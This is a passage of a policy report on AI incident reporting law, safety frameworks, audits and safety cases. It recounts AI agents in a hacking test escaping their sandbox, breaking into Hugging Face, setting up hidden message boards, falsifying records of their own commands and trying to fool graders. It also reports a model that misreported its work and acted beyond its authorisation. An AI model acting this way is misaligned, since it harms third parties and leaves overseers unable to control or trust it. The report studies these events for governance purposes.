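| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Death, or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | The national authority where the incident happened | No | Nothing automatically |
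| EU AI Act, Article 55 (the most capable general-purpose models, since August 2025) | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No | Nothing automatically |
| OECD definition (no legal force) | Any of the four harms | None | Nobody | Listed separately as hazards | Depends on who uses the definition |

Under the AI Act as passed, Article 73 and most other rules on high-risk systems, such as programs that screen job applicants, were to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, in most cases until December 2027. Article 73 has little practical effect before those rules apply, because it covers only high-risk systems. The separate duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for it, such as five days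 for serious cybersecurity breaches.

New York sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. An earlier version of the law defined incidents by the risk of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but the legislature replaced this with California's definition. Illinois has also enacted a law on advanced AI that covers incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

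Whether the July intrusion counts as an incident depends on the definition. OpenAI's agents copied another company's private source code, which fits the OECD's category of harm to property. Under the EU's definition, someone would have to argue that the harm was serious, and California's definition is stricter still.

### The July intrusion under California's law

SB 53 applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, including the four clauses that define a critical safety incident.

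One clause covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or copying them, if this results in death or bodily injury. As far as anyone knows, the July intrusion injured nobody, so the clause does not apply, whatever the agents reached inside OpenAI's network. Similarly, if a foreign intelligence service copied a leading model's weights, the developer would not have to report it under this clause unless somebody was hurt as a result.

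OpenAI lost control of its agents in the everyday sense, but the law's clause on loss of control likewise requires a report only if that loss causes death or bodily injury.

The clause on catastrophes covers harm that results when a "catastrophic risk" materialises. The agents' conduct fits part of the definition closely, because the law lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. But a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage to property. Property includes intangible property such as source code, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. Nothing that Hugging Face or OpenAI has published suggests losses near $1 billion. A lawyer would have to strain the clause to argue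 that it covers the intrusion as a small harm from a risk that might have become catastrophic, because a risk of enormous losses has hardly materialised when the losses are modest.

The last clause comes closest, because it does not require an injury. Developers must report a frontier model that uses deceptive techniques against them to subvert their controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The law makes an exception for evaluations designed to elicit this behaviour. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which was designed to elicit hacking rather than deception of the developer, so the exception does not cover it, although KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads it as doing so. There was also some deception, as METR found agents that had falsified records of their own commands, and many agents were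 looking for ways to fool a grader.

The other conditions are harder to meet. The agents escaped mainly by exploiting software flaws, and OpenAI maintains that the falsified records never reached its monitors. Somebody would also have to judge whether the episode materially increased the risk of a disaster with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and the law doesn't specify how. OpenAI may not have known about the falsified records in July, since METR's investigators found them on their last visit.

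The state's conclusion, reported in September in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), is therefore clearly right on three clauses and defensible on the fourth. A cautious company could still have filed a report under the clause on deception and let the state decide.

The gap comes partly from compromises over the law. Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have given developers 72 hours to report incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including cases where a model acted on its own in ways no user had requested. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong. By September, according to Pho, he was saying Newsom should have gone with the original draft.

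By California's own account, OpenAI had no duty to report the intrusion. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, still sued the company in November, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to the intrusion, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

### Proposals for a wider trigger

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor those models for potential serious incidents. OpenAI would define these incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

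This definition fits the attack on Hugging Face almost exactly, and the word "could" would bring in some near misses. But it leaves out everything that agents do to their own developer, and those are the events that a company might most want to keep to itself. For example, it would not cover the unauthorised message boards that OpenAI's staff noticed in May, or the agents' later attack on OpenAI's research computers.

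In September Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). A panel of four experts advised on the recommendations, which his office released on 18 November. They would expand incident reporting and let the state order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of 15 days, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to work quickly with the legislature to put "full incident reporting" into law. These are still only recommendations, and the legislature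 does not return until 7 December.

A wider and faster reporting duty might have alerted the state before the July intrusion. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff largely understood that agents were using an internal service as a message board. If the law had required OpenAI to report this within 48 hours, the state would have known by 29 June, twelve days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A 15-day limit would have let OpenAI wait until 12 July, the day after the break-in. Neither deadline would have made much difference to the reporting of the intrusion itself, because OpenAI announced its role within about a day of confirming it.

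An early report would have helped only if an official had understood it and acted. OpenAI's leaders had not understood what the message board meant, and the Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes, would have had less information than they did. But officials could have asked questions, and the company would have had to write down in June why it was letting the test continue.

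Sidhu and colleagues report that the main objection to a wide reporting trigger is the burden on companies and authorities, especially if a person must read every report. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review each report a developer submits. Developers run thousands of tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, so a rule that covered every attempt to leave a sandbox could make the serious cases hard to find.

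Requiring companies to report more kinds of incidents may also discourage them from looking for incidents. SB 53's deadline runs from the day the developer discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its agents poorly has less to report. Extending the law to more kinds of minor events will make a careful company's record look even worse compared with a careless one's. A duty to monitor, which OpenAI proposes, would reduce this problem if someone outside the company checked the monitoring.

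The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, takes a position between the two sides in *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others. The report warns that regulating early may lock in policies that do not work, while regulating late leaves people exposed. It treats SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, but recommends that California make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One of its writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which will receive incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic, which will send them.

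Separate deadlines for serious and lesser incidents would answer much of the objection about volume. Developers could report within 48 hours when a model gets into somebody else's systems or escapes its test environment, and summarise lesser events periodically. SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state a summary, every three months by default, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The legislature could add near misses to those summaries without creating a new procedure.

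### Getting the facts right

Reports filed quickly are often wrong. OpenAI's first public explanation of the July intrusion got the agents' motive wrong, and a report filed within 48 hours, or even 15 days, would have contained the same mistake. Under SB 53, a developer "may" file an amended report when it learns more, but does not have to. If California shortens the deadline, it also needs to require a follow-up report.

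The European Commission's draft form for serious incidents handles this better. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it at first covers only what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the definitive cause for a final report. California's form requires only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. The OECD's reporting framework covers much more from the start, including whether the AI system caused the harm directly or contributed to it.

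Even dates can be hard to supply, because the Commission asks when an incident started, when it ended and when somebody detected it without defining these terms. The July intrusion could have started on 12 May, when an agent left the first note, or on 11 July, when agents entered Hugging Face's systems. It could have ended on 13 July, when Hugging Face locked them out, or on 29 July, when OpenAI stopped the last known copy of the models involved. Depending on the dates used, the delay between start and detection could be anything from a few days to more than two months.

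The number of incidents here is equally unclear. About 700 agents took part in the attack, and they also broke into a program belonging to a customer of another company. Counting by victim gives at least two incidents and counting by agent gives hundreds, while most people would say there was one. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count incidents as an open problem, and a law that required more reporting would have to define a method.

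### Near misses in aviation and computer security

Aviation has the best-known system for collecting reports of near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood their clearance to approach the airport, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines.

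The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to fill this gap. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics report dangerous situations to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names and publishes many of the reports in a database. The aviation regulator generally does not fine a pilot or suspend a licence for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

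Like aviation's reporting system, California's law keeps incident reports confidential, but it does not promise a company lighter treatment for what it admits. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the public can also report incidents confidentially through a portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Not promising leniency makes sense because a company might otherwise report an incident mainly to escape liability for it. Aviation's leniency mostly benefits individuals who made honest mistakes, so the closest equivalent in AI would protect employees.

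That protection is currently limited. Late amendments to SB 53 restricted its whistleblower safeguards to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). A programmer who maintained the software service that OpenAI's agents turned into a message board might not qualify. California's November recommendations would extend the safeguards to contractors and former employees, and CSIS lists New York's RAISE Act among the few frameworks without whistleblower protection.

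Anonymity is also harder to provide in AI. Thousands of crews fly similar aircraft, so a report without names rarely identifies anyone. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and a report about agents attacking a website during a hacking test would narrow the source to two or three of them. The agency could delay publication or combine several cases, but other developers need details to check whether their systems have the same weakness. One solution would be to send developers the details quickly and in confidence, then publish a less specific version later.

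Computer security relies more on victims to report incidents. California requires companies to disclose when hackers have stolen people's personal data. A 2022 federal law directs regulators to require operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyberattacks within 72 hours, and it limits how the reports can be used to punish the companies that file them. Victims usually notice the damage first, as in July, when Hugging Face published its account five days before OpenAI announced its role.

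Victims often cannot tell that an AI agent was responsible for an attack. Hugging Face could tell, but it did not know whose agent it was. A smaller victim without its expertise might never have recognised the attack as the work of AI agents. If one office had received both Hugging Face's report and earlier reports about agents escaping at OpenAI, an official might have connected them several days before the companies did.

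### How the public databases work

Because official reports stay confidential, researchers depend on public databases. The best known, the AI Incident Database, grew out of work by Sean McGregor. It includes any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and a leaderboard credits the people who contribute most. Editors decide whether each report describes a new incident or belongs with one already in the database.

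The OECD's monitor uses software to scan reputable news outlets and group articles about the same event. The AIAAIC Repository, a third database, accepts submissions from the public and includes controversies as well as incidents. Its definition covers an event that "becomes public" and causes or could cause harm.

These rules lead to different counts. The July intrusion belongs in all three databases, but an agent that escaped its sandbox and did no damage would be an incident in two of them and at most a hazard in the OECD's. Using software instead of editors also affects how many duplicates a database contains. Hugging Face's first announcement described an unknown attacker, and OpenAI's described a test that had gone wrong. A program might count these as two events, but an editor who had followed the story would merge them.

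Repeated failures, such as lawyers citing precedents that a chatbot made up, cause a similar problem. An editor could log each case separately or create one entry for the whole pattern, and the choice could change the yearly total by hundreds even if chatbots behaved the same way.

Entries are sometimes disputed as well. The word "alleged" allows the AI Incident Database to include unproven accusations, which makes it faster and more complete but less reliable. A company may deny that its model caused the harm, and an editor who has only news articles cannot settle the question. Editors can also disagree on how to classify an undisputed incident. The database therefore hosts several classification schemes, including one from CSET that separates tangible from intangible harm and another that records technical causes. Sidhu and colleagues note that none of these schemes covers the full database,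 so a search for one type of harm finds only labelled entries.

### Why a rising count is hard to read

Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56 per cent more than for 2023. It is tempting to conclude that AI became more dangerous, but the count depends on three things:

recorded incidents = uses of AI × incidents per use × share of incidents recorded

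The 56 per cent rise in the published count is consistent with either a fall or a rise in incidents per use. If AI use doubled in 2024 and the database captured the same share of incidents as before, incidents per use would have fallen by 22 per cent (1.56 / 2 = 0.78). If use grew by only 20 per cent and the database captured half as large a share because companies became more secretive, incidents per use would have risen to 2.6 times the earlier level.

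The amount of use is the easier of the two missing numbers to supply. Airlines report flight hours, so American investigators can publish accidents per 100,000 hours flown. AI developers could publish how many conversations their chatbots have and how many hours their agents run, preferably by type of task, since an hour of summarising documents carries less risk than an hour of controlling a company's servers.

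The share of incidents recorded is much harder to estimate. Newspapers prefer dramatic stories about famous companies and lose interest once a type of failure becomes familiar. A thousand people who each lose a little money to a chatbot's bad advice may never appear in the news. Comparing databases, as one would compare two red teams' findings, is of limited help because the databases draw on many of the same news stories. Their entries therefore overlap heavily even if all of them miss most incidents.

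The same caution applies to comparisons between products. If 60 per cent of the chatbot incidents in a database involve ChatGPT, this may mean only that most chatbot users use ChatGPT. Even NASA, whose collection of voluntary incident reports is far larger and more detailed than any for AI, warns researchers not to use it to estimate how common a problem is.

Incident records are much better evidence about what can go wrong. One well-documented case proves that a type of failure happens outside the laboratory, and a developer can add it to a threat model or turn it into a test. Several cases with the same cause suggest where to look for a fix, but only if the records include the cause, and news articles seldom contain the logs that investigators need. Records of AI agents may be especially poor. Sidhu and colleagues warn that current agents' memory systems may not preserve enough for anyone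 to trace what happened.

From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Unless companies report more than the law requires, the first summary could list no incidents, which readers could easily mistake for evidence that none occurred. But the governor's office wrote in November of dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms.

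## How the evidence is used in decisions

In most cases the developer decides whether its test results, monitoring records and incidents justify holding a model back. The largest developers make that decision under safety frameworks, which are published rules linking test results to required safeguards and to decisions about development and release. In California, SB 53 lets the state collect incident reports from a developer but gives it no power to order a model's withdrawal.

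### From a threshold to a decision

A safety framework has to connect a threshold set in advance, a test, a judgement about the result, a required safeguard, and a person with the power to stop the work. OpenAI went through all of these with GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in early August 2026 the company said it "cannot rule out" that the model had "critical" hacking abilities. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI had designated Astra as critical by its release in September, the first of its models to reach that level.

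| Step | What OpenAI did with Astra | How the step can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Defined "critical" as the potential to find and exploit unknown flaws across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance | The company sets the threshold too high, or moves it when a model comes close |
| Test | Ran its own hacking evaluations | The test misses an ability, or the model recognises the test |
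| Judgement | Concluded that it could not rule out critical abilities | Staff read an unclear result in the way that suits the schedule |
| Safeguard | Tightened internal security and kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers | The safeguard works less well in use than in the test |
| Power to stop | Paused internal activities that did not meet the stricter rules | Staff see a problem and let the work continue, as at OpenAI on 27 June |

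If a company adds safeguards only after a test has demonstrated a dangerous ability, poor testing leads to fewer restrictions. Adding safeguards whenever the company cannot rule out the ability gives it a reason to test well, because poor testing then leads to more restrictions.

OpenAI paused part of its frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion, then continued smaller experiments under stricter controls. It held back some larger runs for longer and restarted the large run on 28 August under new safety and security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had insisted, days before OpenAI spoke publicly about its pause, that its own safety measures were solid enough for it not to slow down. Both decisions could have been right, since the two companies had different models and different incidents, but outsiders had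 no way to tell whether they were.

### What an audit checks

Security managers have worked with such written procedures for decades. ISO/IEC 27001, the main international standard for managing information security, sets out how an organisation should decide which parts of its business to cover, assess the risks, choose controls, assign responsibility and correct what goes wrong. Auditors from a certification body read the documents, interview staff and examine a sample of records. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the same approach to AI and adds an assessment of how a system could affect individuals and society. Anthropic announced its certification under this newer standard in January 2025.

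These audits check whether a company has suitable procedures and follows them, which is different from measuring risk. Suppose a company's rules require staff to send 500 harmful requests to each new model, and a manager to sign the release if the model refuses them all. An auditor picks ten releases, finds ten test records and ten signatures, and reports full compliance. By the rule of three from section 4, 500 refusals are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.6 per cent. If the rules had required only 50 requests, that limit would be about 6 per cent, and the auditor could still have reported full compliance.

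A good auditor might question such a small test. But under both standards, the organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so a customer can't tell from the certificate how much risk remains.

An audit is more useful than red-teaming for finding out whether anyone would act on a bad result. An auditor at OpenAI in June could have asked questions that red-teaming the model would not have answered, such as who was allowed to stop a hacking test, what evidence that person needed and when staff had last practised stopping one.

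### What each company can be held to

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to publishing risk reports that argue in detail for their conclusions. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment part rests on eight numbered claims and lists ways they could be wrong, for example if models recognise tests more often than the company believes. Critics can therefore challenge a specific claim instead of a general assurance.

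OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for a "critical" model during development, not only before release. The promise is demanding, because the July intrusion happened during internal testing. The August pause is evidence that OpenAI acted on the promise at least once.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case review before the company releases a model that has reached one of the framework's critical capability levels. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. This version also extended the reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Outsiders can ask Google whether a review took place, but the framework does not commit the company to publishing the full safety case, so they may not learn how good the argument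 was.

### What companies must publish

SB 53 turns some of these promises into legal duties. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, reduces that risk, protects its models' weights and uses outside evaluators. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow its own framework.

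The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way of complying with the AI Act. Companies that sign it send the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each of their most capable models, with the evidence and the reasons for releasing the model. They have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

A law that punishes broken promises gives companies a reason to promise less. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to show how it meets the Californian and European rules, and keeps its Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its work on the most serious risks. There are innocent reasons for having two documents, since the laws define catastrophic risk in their own way and depend on how much computing a developer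 used. But a regulator may find it easier to enforce the Frontier Governance Framework than the stricter Preparedness Framework.

In their report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer and colleagues describe SB 53's approach as "trust but verify". Companies design their own practices because they hold most of the expertise, and the government checks what they say. SB 53 already gives companies this discretion, but it does not require an independent audit, and the report concludes that California still needs to strengthen the bodies that could check companies' claims.

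### Promises that changed

Anthropic's policy once committed the company to pause if it could not show that its safeguards were adequate. According to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, version 3, from 2026, dropped the unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Calvin also objected that Anthropic had written a separate, weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on how it uses models internally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his list of complaints.

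Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. More broadly, he argues that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry only if it stays at the frontier, and that it has accepted commercial costs for safety, for example by using strict biological filters and delaying its Mythos model.

The case for flexibility is reasonable. A company that wrote its thresholds in 2023 could not have known which tests would still be informative in 2026, and if one careful company stops, its less careful rivals may carry on. The list of sacrifices Anthropic has made is a weaker defence, because other people could have planned around a commitment to stop, but they learn about voluntary sacrifices only afterwards.

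OpenAI added a similar exception to its framework in April 2025. If a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could relax its own requirements, provided it said so publicly and judged that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI is now revising the framework again and has tightened the isolation, network access and permissions of its research systems.

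Revising a threshold does not always weaken it. Anthropic's August report lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, and better evidence may well have justified the changes. But a company should make changes like these before it tests the next model, for the reason given in section 1.

### A safety case, step by step

*Safety cases* come from industries such as defence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds for AI misuse. An inability case is an argument that the model lacks a dangerous ability. A control case is an argument that, although the model has the ability, safeguards will stop people from using it.

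*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a control case for an imaginary developer whose model could help a novice with less than $30,000 cause large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that the model adds less than a fixed amount, T, to the harm expected each year.

The developer starts by measuring red-team effort. Experts write a set of requests that a novice would need answered, and skilled testers try to get the answers past the safeguards. For each tester, the developer plots the hours spent against the number of requests fulfilled, giving partial credit for partly useful answers. Bans would interrupt this work, so the developer tells testers when they would have been banned and adds the time a novice would need to get a new account, which a separate team measures.

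An "uplift model" then converts hours into harm. Let a be the number of attempts a year, D the damage from a successful one, f(t) the distribution of the time t that novices are willing to spend, and p(t) the chance of success after that time. The expected yearly harm is:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer calculates the harm, R, once for the model with safeguards and again for no model. The difference is the harm that the model adds. Safeguards reduce this added harm by making each level of success take longer to reach, so more people give up before reaching it.

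Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 novices a year make an attempt and each success does $100 million of damage. A novice needs 300 answers from the model and can use five a day, so the work takes 60 days without safeguards. Novices who finish have a 10 per cent chance of success. If 40 per cent would persist for 60 days, the expected harm is 20 × 0.4 × 0.1 × $100 million, or $80 million a year. Now suppose, based on the red team's results, that safeguards add 90 days. If only 5 per cent of novices would persist for 150 days, the expected harm falls to $10 million a year. If the expected harm without the model would be $2 million, the model adds $8 million, which is within a limit of $20 million.

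Response time matters because somebody may find a universal jailbreak after release. The jailbreak removes the extra 90 days, but a novice who starts that day still needs 60 days. A developer that repairs the flaw or restricts access within a month stops that person halfway. Somebody who already has 200 of the 300 answers needs only 20 more days, so the developer has to simulate attempts at every stage. In Clymer and colleagues' simulated example, the risk took three months to pass the limit, so a one-month response was fast enough. The one-month figure is arbitrary, and they recommend that developers practise the response before release.

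The complete argument is that the developer has identified the only serious route to harm, that its tests do not overstate how well the safeguards work, that the estimated harm will stay below the threshold T for at least the next month, that the developer can respond within that month, and that it will keep the safeguards in place. To keep the estimate current, red-teamers keep searching for jailbreaks after release and buy them on black markets.

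The weakest premise is probably the one about how novices react to delay. A developer can measure its testers' hours and rehearse its response, but it has very little evidence on how long a would-be mass murderer will persist. In the invented example, if 15 per cent of novices rather than 5 per cent would last 150 days, the model adds $28 million and fails. This figure rests mainly on expert judgement. The simulation also assumes that a public jailbreak does not increase the number of attempts, though it easily could.

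Late detection is another concern, because the month begins only when the developer learns of the jailbreak, and a criminal who keeps the jailbreak secret may have been using it for weeks by then.

Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and admit that some of its assumptions are false. A developer can choose cautious values, but overly cautious ones would cause false alarms and burden companies needlessly. The calculation also leaves out harms that need only a few requests or happen within days. This omission matters more now than in 2025, because some attacks by a model with Astra's hacking abilities could finish in much less than a month.

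### The release that OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch that October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product. In the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But it did poorly on alignment tests, which measure how well a model's behaviour matches what people want.

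Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had or had not done. It also failed on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", because it continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. These problems are more dangerous together, because a user who gets a false account of an agent's actions cannot tell that it has exceeded its instructions.

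OpenAI's latest model was useful partly because it was persistent. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that Jain said OpenAI had to balance this persistence against unauthorised behaviour, and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorisation.

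Beaumont, writing for the Associated Press, called the decision a delay, but *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed it would not release this model at all. The company turned to making later models safer and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

OpenAI's decision is some of the best evidence that safety tests can change what a company sells. None of the six early red-teaming exercises described in section 3 led a developer to withhold a model. OpenAI gave up a more capable product within weeks of its launch, over behaviour that many customers might have tolerated. It announced the decision a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when it was useful to appear cautious, but that does little to explain why it gave up a finished model.

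The decision is harder to assess as an example of a framework at work, because OpenAI did not say in these accounts what the bar was, when it set the bar or by how much the model missed it. The comparison with the previous model is clear, but a relative standard depends on how that model performed. A new model that misleads users in 3 per cent of tasks would fail if the previous model did so in 2 per cent and pass if the previous model did so in 4 per cent, although users would be misled just as often either way. A fixed limit alongside the comparison would prevent this.

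OpenAI also needs to apply the standard before its own staff use a model, because cancelling a public release protects customers but would not have prevented the July intrusion. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had introduced an alignment evaluation that could block internal use.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's August report concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR and published on 20 October, examined that conclusion. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its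 methods would detect a higher risk.

The structure of the report helps to explain how they could accept its conclusion while rejecting much of the support for it. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that if it had, the harm would be "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Even Anthropic words the last claim cautiously. If a reader also doubts that the company would have noticed misalignment, the conclusion depends mostly on the claim about abilities.

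That is an inability argument, and it gets weaker as models improve. A year earlier, METR (2025) had made a similar judgement in its review of Anthropic's pilot report, agreeing that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, partly because Opus 4 had limited capabilities. Anthropic's models have improved a lot since then, so the argument has to be made again for each new model, and it will eventually fail.

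The October reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report. These examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public report would therefore have thought too well of the monitoring, and would have had no way to know this.

A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), followed on 5 November. It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time from AI that automates research. But METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed its early warning threshold. This is compatible with low risk, because the threshold is meant to be crossed before the danger arrives. Crossing it still matters, because it is meant to be the company's signal to prepare.

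METR had far more access for its second review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared on the same day, but it published less of what it saw. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before release under different terms again.

| Review of Anthropic in 2026 | What METR could use | Anthropic's rights over the text | What happened |
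|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, a staff interview and ten working days with the model | Review and edit | METR approved the final text for Anthropic's system card |
| Misalignment, October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Veto or redact | No redactions, and minor changes after Anthropic's comments |
| Automated research, November | The private risk report and extensive other non-public data | Redact non-public information | METR shared its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |

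Anthropic said the November redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a fair reason, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research could help rivals speed up theirs. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. METR tried to limit this problem by listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have read it differently.

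### Who should judge

Developers know their models best and can act within hours. They can run experiments that no outsider could afford, and the cancelled GPT-6.1 release suggests that their safety staff sometimes succeed in arguing against a launch. But developers also have the strongest interest in a favourable result. OpenAI wants the leading laboratories to develop common standards together, with or without government support. It also supports international rules on when development should slow or stop. Common standards would make it harder for one company to choose a test that suits it, but the companies would still be writing their own rules.

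In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access to Anthropic, much like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. The last point is the most serious because it means Anthropic could end METR's oversight after a bad report, which a bank cannot do to its supervisor.

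METR has no power to insist on access, but its work shows that an evaluator without legal powers can publish unwelcome findings. Its October review was unflattering, and Anthropic had the right to veto it but did not. METR also ran a pilot assessment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, so it depends less on any single company's goodwill. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that no redactions hid anything important to METR's conclusions, except where noted.

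Professional auditors paid by the developer would solve the staffing problem, but a company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace a strict one with a lenient one, a familiar weakness in financial auditing. METR avoids financial dependence on the company by working unpaid, but it still needs the company's permission. Funding auditors through a levy on all large developers, and having a public body assign them, would remove most of their dependence on the companies they audit.

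Public bodies can have legal powers and do not have to please the company, but they may lack the expertise, and they also make mistakes. In June the US government's export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 over a jailbreak that, by Anthropic's account, exposed only routine defensive work. Government also has the problem of social ties, because few people understand the subject and agencies and companies hire from the same small group, as the Carnegie writers' later jobs show.

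The most workable arrangement is probably for developers to run the tests, outside evaluators with guaranteed access to check them, and a public body to appoint the evaluators and be able to demand records. This would be slower than what exists now and would give more people access to confidential information.

### Procedure in place of safety

A deeper objection is that these procedures could become security theatre, as critics said of red teaming (section 3). Thresholds with official names, certificates, thousands of hours of red teaming and long risk reports are easier to see than the risk that remains. A company can follow every rule in its framework and still release a dangerous model if it set the threshold in the wrong place. Singhal's complaint that developers set the limits for their own products (section 1) applies here.

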